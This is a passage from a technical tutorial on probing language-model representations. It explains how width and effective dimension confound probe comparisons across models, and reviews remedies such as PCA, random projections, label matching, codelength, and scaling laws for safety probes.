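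The gap can also shrink because the random network improves more than the trained one. Zhong and Andreas's results show how large this effect can be, although their random transformers aren't proper probing baselines because their embeddings were trained. The table gives median test accuracy in percent at two widths.

| Task | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
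|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding a value in a list | 7.5 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Decimal addition | 26.6 | 67.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Checking parentheses | 87.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 |

On modular addition, the gap between the trained and random networks falls from 96 points to zero as width increases, but the wide trained network hasn't learned any less than the narrow one. Once the trained and random networks both score near 100%, the gap can't show which has the better representation. Harder test examples or fewer labels would leave more room for a difference. It also helps to use the error-reduction ratio from Liétard and colleagues, replacing the control task's error with the random network's. In Zhang and Bowman's full-data results, the gap on parts of speech is only 3.2 points, but the trained network's error rate is half the random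 network's.

The random score is better understood as what a probe could achieve without learned features than as the part of the trained score that comes from width. Subtracting it from the trained score doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because training can also remove information that a random network keeps. Zhang and Bowman's trained models had lost some of the information about neighboring words that untrained networks keep, so probes on the two kinds of network probably used different information to reach similar scores.

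### Same width, different effective dimension

Random and trained networks of equal width can give a probe different numbers of usable dimensions. States that vary equally along 4,096 directions have a participation ratio of 4,096. If one direction accounts for half the variance and the rest share the other half equally, the ratio drops to about 4, and the low-variance directions are much harder for a penalized probe to use.

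A random baseline can overstate or understate how much width contributes to the trained model's score. It overstates the contribution if the random states spread more evenly than the trained ones, because the probe can then memorize more easily, and understates it if the random layers squeeze the states into a few directions. Measuring the effective dimension of both networks shows whether this is a concern, and giving both probes the same number of dimensions addresses it more directly.

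Comparing a trained network with a random one of the same width doesn't show what the trained network has learned, though. Barenholtz's static word vectors predicted places' coordinates moderately well from word associations alone, so a language model that had learned only such associations would probably beat a fully random network easily on the same task. A network with trained word embeddings and random upper layers would be a stricter baseline, because the embeddings already contain many of these associations. Even then, the trained model's remaining advantage could come from more facts, better cues or an accidental combination like Marks's XORs, and a larger model may have more of all three.

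## Matching dimension between models of different sizes

Probing a random network measures how accurate a probe can be at a given width when the network has learned nothing, but a probe on a large model still reads more coordinates than a probe on a small one. A more direct check is to give both probes the same number of dimensions and see whether the larger model's probe is still more accurate.

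Researchers ran into this problem early with sentence encoders such as InferSent. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) pointed out that three earlier studies, including Wieting and Kiela's, had found that scores from a linear classifier rise with vector size, but that each extra dimension adds less than the one before. Eger and colleagues then trained Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from its neighbors, on Wikipedia with several vector sizes. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and ran logistic regression on six classification tasks. Larger vectors scored higher, although the method and the training text stayed the same.

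The Universal Sentence Encoder, with 512 dimensions, and Sent2Vec, with 700, are more elaborate encoders, but they had little or no advantage over these averaged word vectors at equal size. The test doesn't show why size helps, because a larger Word2Vec vector can hold more information about a word and is also easier to separate linearly.

### Cutting every model to k principal components

The most common way to match models is to project each one's states onto their top k principal components. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) kept 64 components each for Qwen3-32B (5,120 dimensions) and Llama-3.3-70B (8,192) and trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. For the difference-of-means probe, AUROC differed from the full-width result by less than one percentage point. Barenholtz reduced Llama-2 7B to 300 components, also with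 little loss of accuracy.

But principal components preserve variance, which may have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the states vary along 65 perpendicular directions, 64 of which are unrelated to the concept and have a variance of 100 each. Along the last direction, the two classes are centered at +1.5 and −1.5, with a noise variance of 1. A good probe on all 65 directions is 93% accurate. The top 64 components keep 99.95% of the variance, but a probe on them performs at chance.

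Some real signals do lie mostly outside the top components. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained a linear probe on GPT-2 to detect tokens that the model predicted worse than its confidence suggested. The top ten principal components captured only 3.7% of the probe's direction, when ten random directions out of 768 would capture about 1.3%. (This understates their influence somewhat, because a small weight on a high-variance component can still change the probe's output a lot.)

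The effect of removing components also depends on the type of probe. Logistic regression can put large weights on low-variance components, but a difference-of-means probe doesn't enlarge its weights to compensate for low variance, so it usually loses less accuracy when those components are removed. Yao and colleagues checked the effect only for difference of means, then used 64 components for logistic regression as well. They argued that the discarded components hold little variance because even the 64th explains well under 1%. That doesn't follow, because thousands of small shares can add up. If the i-th component's variance is proportional to 1/i, then at a width of 8,192 the 64th component has 0.16% of the variance, and all the later components combined have half.

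The same k can also keep different shares of variance in different models. If variances are proportional to 1/i, 64 components keep 66% of the variance at a width of 768 but 53% at 4,096. Keeping 66% in the wider model would take about 193 components, so the two models' probes would read different numbers of dimensions. Because a researcher can't match both the number of components and the share of variance, plotting accuracy against k for each model is better than picking one value.

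### Random projections and equal labels per dimension

A random projection multiplies each state by a random k × d matrix. It doesn't favor high-variance directions, and it roughly preserves the relative distances between states when k is large enough. But it can discard more of a wide model's signal than of a narrow model's.

In the earlier Gaussian example, where noise is equal in every direction, projecting from d dimensions to k keeps on average a fraction k/d of s², the squared separation between the classes, and leaves the noise in each remaining direction unchanged. The table compares a narrow model of width 512 with two versions of a model of width 4,096. One version has the same s² as the narrow model, so the concept is just as clear, while in the other s² grows in proportion to width. All scores are held-out accuracies for the difference-of-means probe.

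| Method | Narrow model | Wide model, same signal | Wide model, growing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching, 1,000 labels each | 91% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Random projection to 512, 1,000 labels each | 91% | 62% | 91% |
| Equal labels per dimension (8,000 for the wide model) | 91% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Randomly projecting the wide model's states down to the narrow model's dimension makes the wide model look much worse when both models have the same signal, and hides its advantage when its signal is stronger. The projection loses less when the states vary mainly along a few directions, as in Sorscher and colleagues' image network.

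Matching the number of labels per dimension gives the right answer in both cases because the estimation error in this model depends only on d/N. Cover's threshold also depends only on this ratio, so matching the ratio equalizes how easily the probes can memorize labels. This is the best of these methods if labels are plentiful. If they aren't, a researcher can train the smaller model's probe on fewer labels. To match 2,000 labels at a width of 8,192, the probe for a model of width 768 would get 188. Scores from so few labels are noisy, so the researcher should average over many random subsets.

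Carmichael matched models this way, using labels that needed no annotation because they came from the models' own prediction errors. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the model's loss on each token, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the state vector. With 350 training tokens per dimension, the score barely changed across four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.288 at 124 million parameters to 0.296 at 1.5 billion.

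Using the same ratio of tokens to dimensions for every model can still produce a false effect of size. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score stayed near 0.15 from 150 to 450 tokens per dimension, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael therefore used 600 for this model and 350 for the other Qwen models. At 350 for every model, the 0.5B model would have scored about 0.15 and the 1.5B model 0.275, which would have looked like a large gain from size. The problem showed up only when the number of labels was increased. Repeating the training with new random seeds would not have revealed it, because results at the low setting varied very little.

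### Enlarging the small model or restricting the probe

Researchers can also use random features to expand the smaller model's states to the larger width. The expansion needs a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, to add new directions. If a probe on the expanded states matches a probe on the larger model, random combinations of what the smaller model already encodes can explain the difference. If it doesn't, the larger model may have learned something more, or the random features may have been the wrong ones. Eger and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers enlarged simple baselines by joining several kinds of word vectors. That adds learned information as well as dimensions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

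Some researchers instead limit the probe to a fixed number of neurons, meaning individual coordinates. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such sparse probes on Pythia models of several sizes. A wider model has more neurons to choose from, so the best k of them will look better by chance unless the researcher scores them on separate data. A sparse probe's accuracy also depends on whether the concept lines up with individual neurons, which it may not. Hernandez and Andreas (2021) found in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* that a few directions in BERT were enough to identify parts of speech. But when they removed the least useful remaining neuron at each step, the probe needed more than half of the 768 neurons to stay within 5 points of its best accuracy. Their procedure might have missed a smaller set, but a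 model could encode a concept well and still do badly on a sparse probe.

Another option is to limit the probe's rank. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a probing toolkit, does this less strictly by penalizing the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values and approximates its rank. For a probe with a single weight vector, it is just the vector's length, so this is another penalty on large weights.

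Ferreira and colleagues also warn of a bias opposite to the one Eger and colleagues describe. Smaller states can reach their maximum accuracy with a simpler probe, so a tight restriction may make the smaller model look better. A comparison is more convincing if the same model leads across a wide range of restrictions.

### Equal width can hide unequal dimension

The participation ratio, used earlier for the spread of a single class, works equally well for all of a model's states together. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component,

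effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimension is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares. For four directions with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 8² / 22, or about 2.9. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i, the effective dimension is 32 at a width of 768 and 48 at a width of 4,096, so a fivefold increase in width raises it by only half.

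The participation ratio depends on the scale of the coordinates. A hundred uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance have an effective dimension of 100, but multiplying one of them by 10 reduces it to 3.9. An unpenalized probe can undo this change by dividing one weight by 10, so it can still separate the same labelings. The measure is therefore more relevant to penalized probes. Standardizing the coordinates first can change both the ratio and a comparison between models. When Eger and colleagues standardized and rescaled their sentence vectors, the ranking of several encoders changed.

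Training and depth both affect how widely states spread. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of states from 11 models, which is a different measure from the participation ratio. Mistral-7B's states have 4,096 dimensions at every layer, but their intrinsic dimension rose from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few layers. Probes for whether an answer was correct worked best at layer 23, before this rise. Across all the models, intrinsic dimension explained only 18% of the variation in probe scores.

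### Finding the smallest subspace that works

Instead of fixing the dimension and comparing accuracies, a researcher can fix the accuracy and compare dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest k that satisfies

accuracy on full states − accuracy on k dimensions ≤ 0.05

For each k, they trained a projection to k dimensions together with a small nonlinear network that took the result as input. They tried every k up to 32, then doubled k at each step. Because the network was nonlinear, the test measured how compactly the states encode a property, whether or not the encoding is linear.

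Part-of-speech tagging needed 5 dimensions in BERT's first layer and 14 in the same layer of an untrained BERT. Both networks are 768 wide, so training accounts for the difference. The comparison may understate the effect of training, because each probe only had to come within 5 points of its own network's best accuracy, and the untrained network's best was lower.

In a control task that assigned each word a random tag, the probe needed 128 dimensions in the trained model's first layer. This suggests that real parts of speech occupy few dimensions because of how the model organizes words, rather than because a flexible probe can fit any labels in a small space.

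However, fewer dimensions don't always mean a better encoding. BERT's word embeddings needed 4 dimensions and reached 81% accuracy, while layer 8 needed 7 and reached 88%. Using the same accuracy target for all model sizes would prevent a model from looking better because its maximum accuracy is low.

Hernandez and Andreas also checked whether BERT uses the subspaces. They found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes types of verbs, such as singular from plural, and removed it from the final layer. BERT became worse at predicting verbs that agreed with their subjects, but its noun predictions barely changed. Removing a subspace that the probe had found by accident would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

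Cho and colleagues used a related method to compare models at equal k. Their probes predicted whether answers to questions were correct, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They used partial least squares to find the directions along which the states varied most closely with the labels, then gave the probe only those directions. The table shows AUROC for full states and for five directions. Small differences between the columns mean little because the scores come from separate experiments.

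| Model | Width | Full state | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 1,280 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The larger model in each family still scores higher when the probe is limited to five directions, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. The jump from GPT-2 to the newer families is much larger, but it may not be due to size, because every model under a billion parameters in this study was a base model and every larger one was also trained to follow instructions.

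Matching k controls less with partial least squares than with principal components, because partial least squares uses the labels to choose its directions. With two classes, the first direction is the difference of means, which draws on all d coordinates. With k = 1, the probe could therefore memorize as easily as an ordinary difference-of-means probe. Hernandez and Andreas's learned projections have the same weakness, though it doesn't affect their comparison of two networks of equal width. To match the opportunity to memorize across models of different widths, a researcher has to choose the directions without the labels.

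### Checkpoints and models of equal width

Some comparisons need no projection because the models already have the same width. The simplest is between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. If a probe is more accurate on a later checkpoint than on an earlier one, extra coordinates can't be the reason.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed Pythia models this way. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, then added distracting words and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. A linear probe predicted that task from the middle layer's state at the end of the question. The pairs changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorizing a name's usual task couldn't help. Guessing among the six tasks in a prompt would be right 16.7% of the time. The table shows the rank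 correlation between probe accuracy and training step, which measures how consistently accuracy rose during training. A value of 1 means that every later checkpoint scored higher.

| Model | Width | Correlation with training step | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | −0.24 | near chance |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.47 | near chance |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.89 | 65–71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 1.00 | 65–71% |
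| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.96 | 65–71% |

Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8B model because some of its published checkpoints were duplicates. The correlations for the two smallest models were not statistically significant.

The rise within each of the three larger models must come from training. The 6.9B model finished in the same range as the two models half as wide, so doubling the width brought no clear gain. The difference between 410M and 1B is harder to interpret because those models differ in width, depth and number of parameters. In a second implementation, which chose the layer differently, accuracy on the 1.4B model rose from 26% to 97%, while the 410M model again showed no clear rise. The trend therefore seems more reliable than the exact scores.

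Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B allow another comparison at fixed width. Both are 2,048 wide and were trained on the same data, but the 1B model has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, while the 1.4B model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Carmichael measured the error signal in both models throughout training.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
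| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

By the end, the larger model was better at predicting text, but its error signal was less than half as strong as the smaller model's. Pythia-410M has the same number of layers and heads as the 1.4B model but half the width, and it scored almost the same, at 0.105. Depth or the number of heads may matter more than width for this signal. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads.

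Carmichael says the 1.4B model lost the signal, but the scores fluctuate a lot, and at step 64,000 the gap between the models was only 0.043. The 1B model's highest score also came at the first checkpoint, when it could barely predict text. This early peak suggests the probe may be detecting something fairly simple.

Even models with the same width and depth can have different scores. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, but Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama scored 0.093. Differences in training are the most likely reason.

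### Brain recordings at equal embedding size

*Scale matters* compares language models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, one of the widest ranges among studies that control for dimension. It used recordings from electrodes on the surface of people's brains as they listened to a 30-minute story. The researchers ran the transcript through each model and used ridge regression to predict the activity at each electrode from the model's state for each word. Predictions improved roughly with the logarithm of model size, leveling off at around 7 billion parameters.

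The researchers repeated the analysis after using principal components to reduce every model's states to the same number of dimensions. The logarithmic trend remained, but predictions were significantly worse overall. One reviewer noticed that larger models seemed to lose more accuracy. The researchers replied that the reduction may discard low-variance features that ridge regression can use. They also switched from ridge regression to ordinary least squares for this test, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the reduction.

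The result is good evidence that width doesn't explain the whole trend, since the top components of larger models predicted brain activity better. But the electrical signals being predicted could reflect word meaning, grammar, sound or how surprising a word is, so better prediction isn't evidence about any particular concept and doesn't show that a model encodes any of these features more abstractly.

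### A protocol for matched comparisons

No single method of matching is reliable alone, but they fail in different ways, so agreement between them is informative. A reasonable protocol has five steps:

1. For every model, report the width, the participation ratio, and the share of variance that each value of k keeps. Do this with and without standardizing the coordinates.
2. Compare full-width probes at equal labels per dimension. Then double the number of labels for every model to check that the ranking doesn't change.
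3. Compare probes on k principal components and on k random projections, with the same labels for every model and several values of k, such as 16, 64 and 256. Fit the components on training inputs only, without labels.
4. Choose the layer and tune the penalty again for each k, as well as for each model. Run the control task and the random networks under the same conditions.
5. Add comparisons at fixed width wherever checkpoints or suitable pairs of models exist.

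If probes on the larger model are more accurate in all of these tests, its extra coordinates are unlikely to be the reason. If the advantage disappears only with principal components, the concept may lie in low-variance directions, and the advantage could still be real. If it disappears only with random projections, the cause may be the signal loss described in the Gaussian example.

Matching can also remove something the larger model learned. If training spreads useful features over more directions, cutting the states to k dimensions discards some of those features along with the unwanted effect of width.

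A more serious limitation is that a correlated cue, such as the model's confidence, can fit in a single direction and so survive every form of matching. In Carmichael's results, removing the effect of confidence reversed the ranking of two models. The probe's correlation with the loss fell from 0.650 to 0.240 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.514 to 0.289 for the smallest GPT-2, so the larger model no longer appeared to encode its errors better.

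## Counting the labels a probe needs

A probe that memorizes can repeat only the labels it has seen, so its test score rises only as fast as the training set covers the items. If the labels follow a regular pattern in the hidden states, a probe may need only a few examples to find it. Two probes can therefore reach the same final accuracy after very different numbers of labels. A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of training labels, shows this difference. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, for example, scored slightly below the trained one with all the labels and far below it with 1% of them.

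### Codelength, step by step

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, condensed the learning curve into one number. Imagine a sender who has both the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender wants to transmit all n labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, they proceed as follows:

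1. They agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far. Their probes are identical, so nobody has to transmit any weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
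5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to all the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose a researcher compares two models using 800 true-or-false labels. For simplicity, assume each probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

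| Labels sent | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 192 | | 377 |

A researcher who trained on the first 400 labels and tested on the rest would see no difference between the models. Model B's code is almost twice as long because its probe learned more slowly.

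If the labels were random coin tosses, the code would take at least 800 bits on average. It could take many more, because encoding a label takes 6.6 bits when the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01. A weakly penalized probe on wide states can easily be this overconfident when it is trained on few labels.

### Real labels, random labels and random networks

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, again on ELMo. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

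| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Each word has a single vector, so the probe can memorize one random tag per word, but it can't distinguish "love" as a noun from "love" as a verb in a given sentence. The random tags still took 75% more bits, because the probe had to learn them word by word.

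In eight of ten settings, probes on the embeddings predicted the random tags more accurately than the real tags, but the real tags had the shorter codelength in all ten. Codelength ranged from 163 to 173 for the real tags and from 275 to 438 for the random tags, so the size of the gap varied across settings even though the order did not.

Codelength also separates ELMo's two upper layers, whose ranking by accuracy depended on the random seed. It ranks the first layer higher, whereas selectivity had ranked the second higher.

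For their second comparison, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The table shows the first layer of each network, along with the embeddings alone.

| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: embeddings | Codelength: trained | Codelength: random | Codelength: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
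| Types of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Types of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

On parts of speech, the random network is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 53% longer. The contrast in error rates is even larger, since the random network makes almost twice as many errors. Codelength is more informative in the last row, where the random layers raised accuracy above that of the embeddings but lengthened the code. These layers supplied some useful context, but in a form that took more labels to learn.

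### Codelength depends on the size of the dataset

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) repeated the ELMo comparison with different numbers of labels. Of the three layers, the word embeddings had the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. Codelength adds up the loss along the whole curve, so a layer that is easy to learn from but limited can have a shorter code than the other layers on a small dataset and a longer one on a large dataset.

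Whitney and colleagues proposed choosing a target loss ε first and counting the labels needed to reach it:

labels needed = the smallest n for which the expected loss after n labels is at most ε

A probe on ELMo's first layer needed about 238,000 labels to reach the target of ε = 0.1, and a probe on the second layer needed about 475,000. A probe on the embeddings did not reach the target with all the available labels, and the method records this instead of ranking the embeddings.

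They also gave an artificial example relevant to correlated cues, which compares two representations. One is a copy of the label with some of its values flipped at random. A probe needs no training to use it, but the flipped values limit its accuracy. The other contains d binary digits, and the label depends on whether a certain subset of them has an odd sum. A suitable learner needs at least d examples to work out the subset, and then makes no errors. Needing few labels is good evidence against memorization but poor evidence that a probe has found the concept, because a superficial cue can resemble the noisy copy.

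Larger models do not always give a shorter codelength. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) compared image networks on 19 datasets, using a code that can switch to a more complex probe as labels accumulate. Among networks trained on labeled images, going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-101 or ResNet-152 brought no improvement. The final states of all three are 2,048 wide. For vision transformers, going from the small to the base model, which doubles the width from 384 to 768, brought a significant improvement. The next step, to a width of 1,024, helped only when the networks had been trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

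### Wu and Wei's scaling laws

The most detailed learning curves for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which Wu and Wei published in October 2026. They probed 20 base models from five families and trained each probe on ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, with three random seeds. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones.

The truth dataset consists of Wikidata facts arranged in minimal pairs, which are pairs of statements that differ only in the part that decides the label. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. The false answer is always a true answer for someone or something else, so it looks just as plausible in isolation. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and the 36,000 test statements use relations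 that were absent from the probe's training data. The separation isn't perfect, because two of the test relations contain a spelling cue. For given names, a classifier that saw only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85.

Wu and Wei's main probe is a linear one that reads every layer and scores every token, then takes the highest smoothed score. They measured its error as E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model, following

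E(N) = A · N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

In this formula, N is the number of model parameters in billions, not the number of labels. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. All seven models were within 0.012 of the curve.

E(N) is the floor that a model approaches as labels accumulate. With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D₀ / (D + D₀), where D₀ = 3,400 / √N

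D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe's error has fallen halfway from chance (0.5) to its floor. For the 7B model, the floor is 0.095 and D₀ is about 1,240, so the predicted error with 10,000 labels is 0.14. Under this law, a probe on a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels for its error to fall the same fraction of the way to its floor.

Wu and Wei also tested a simpler probe, a logistic regression on the last token's state at one layer, with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights). It has as many weights as the model's width. The table gives both probes' half-way points, fitted separately for each model.

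| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Weights in all-layer probe | Half-way labels, all-layer probe | Half-way labels, single-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 243 | 15 |

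The drop from about 8,200 labels to 240 is uneven. With the all-layer probe, the 7B model needed more than twice as many labels as the 3B model. The single-layer probe's half-way point fell with each increase in model size, but the last value is extrapolated because 32 was the smallest number of labels tested.

The trend is also much weaker in some other families. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary, the all-layer probe's D₀ fell as N^(−0.64) for Qwen3.5, but only as N^(−0.16) for Gemma-4 and N^(−0.11) for Ministral-3. At Ministral-3's rate, doubling a model's size reduces the labels needed by about 7%. The error floor fell in all five families, by 7% to 24% with each doubling of model size.

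### What the curves imply about dimension

A million labels are far more than a single-layer probe could fit if they were arbitrary. Even on the 72B model, it has 122 labels per weight, well above Cover's threshold of two. The all-layer probe is less clear because it grows with depth as well as width. On the 72B model it has 655,360 weights, or only about 1.5 labels per weight, so it may have had capacity left over. But the single-layer probe's error also falls, from about 0.26 on the smallest model to about 0.06 on the largest. Memorizing training statements also wouldn't help either probe much on relations absent from its training data.

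The half-way points are stronger evidence, because extra dimensions without signal should make a probe need more labels. Ng studied this problem for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004). An L2 penalty treats all directions in the space alike, so it doesn't favor the few coordinates that matter. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) summarizes the result: in the worst case, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. With an L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero, the number grows only logarithmically.

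Wu and Wei's single-layer probe uses an L2 penalty. Under the earlier Gaussian formula, the half-way point also grows in proportion to width when the signal is fixed. The 72B model is about nine times as wide as the 0.5B model, so the half-way point should have risen about ninefold, but it fell by a factor of more than 100.

Comparing the two probes on the same model also shows the cost of extra coordinates. The all-layer probe on the 72B model has 80 times as many weights as the single-layer probe and needs 16 times as many labels to get half-way to its floor. With 32 labels, its AUROC was 0.28 lower. It overtook the single-layer probe only at 10,000 labels on the three largest models, and at about 32,000 on the others. (The two probes also differ in how they train and which tokens they read, so the number of weights may not be the only reason.)

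The Gaussian formula can also indicate whether a stronger signal alone would explain the fall. If the noise is equal in every direction and the signal strength is set to match each model's final single-layer error, the half-way point would be about 1,300 labels for the 0.5B model and 1,100 for the 72B model. The first is not far from the measured 1,788, but the second is far above the measured 15. A stronger signal would therefore roughly cancel the effect of extra width without producing the large reduction in labels that Wu and Wei found. This rough calculation suggests that truth lies along one of the directions in which the 72B model's states vary most, and that the states vary much less in most other directions.

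This does not show that the larger model encodes truth more abstractly. According to few-shot theory, a higher effective dimension can also reduce the number of labels needed if the distance between the class centers grows at least as fast as the spread. Wu and Wei did not report either quantity.

Factual knowledge is another possible cause. Training statements about facts the model never learned are little better than mislabeled examples, so a probe on a more knowledgeable model could learn faster at first and end with a lower error rate.

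Another of the six tasks, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false, partly controls for knowledge. Wu and Wei kept only pairs of claims for which a 0.5B model had accepted the true version and rejected the false one. Error still fell by 25% with each doubling of model size, faster than on the truth task. Some pairs may have passed the filter through lucky guesses, though, since about one in eight passed and independent coin tosses would pass one in four.

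### Comparisons at equal width

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, and none of the 59 models they probed had random weights. But some results in their appendices compare models of equal width.

The 14B and 32B models are both 5,120 wide. On the truth task, the larger model's all-layer probe needed more labels to reach an error of 0.20 (4,700 against 2,100) but fewer to reach 0.10 (9,900 against 17,000). On the other five tasks, the 32B model needed fewer labels for every target that either model reached. For example, detecting harmful requests hidden in jailbreak prompts with an error of 0.10 took 29,000 labels with the 32B model and 96,000 with the 14B model. More parameters can reduce the need for labels without any increase in width. The 32B model has 64 layers to the 14B model's 48, which gives its all-layer probe a third more weights, but extra weights alone should raise the need for labels.

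With the single-layer probe and a million labels, the truth error of OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training, and to 0.111 in the released model. The released 32B model's error was 0.072, so the gap between the two released models was much smaller than the 7B model's improvement during training.

Further training to follow instructions also made truth easier for probes to learn. At all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the probe's error with 100,000 labels was 13% to 40% lower on the instruction-trained model than on the base model of the same width. The fitted half-way points were about 18 times lower, but these are extrapolations, because they all fall below 32 labels. The probe reads the state at the end of a chat template, just before the assistant's reply, which may partly explain the difference. Instruction training teaches a model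 to prepare its answer at that position, so it could move information about truth there without changing the facts stored in the model.

These comparisons show that a probe can need fewer labels without added width, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from width when width also grows. Wu and Wei tried to predict each model's error from its parameter count, width or number of layers, leaving out one model at a time. Over all six tasks, width and parameter count predicted error almost equally well, and on the truth task width was slightly better. In Qwen2.5, width grows roughly as N^0.44, so a law based on √N is hard to distinguish from one based on width. Distinguishing them would require two models with the same training data and parameter count but different widths, and none of the five families includes such a pair.

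## Testing whether a concept's direction carries over to new conditions

A probe can learn from very few labels and still rely on a direction that works only for the kinds of input in its training set. To test for abstraction directly, a researcher trains the probe under some conditions and tests it under others. Cross-condition generalization is the probe's accuracy on the new conditions. A random train-test split can't measure it, because it puts examples of every condition in both sets.

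Width makes arbitrary labelings easier to separate, but this doesn't help a probe on conditions it has never seen. A small example shows why.

### Two shapes in two colors

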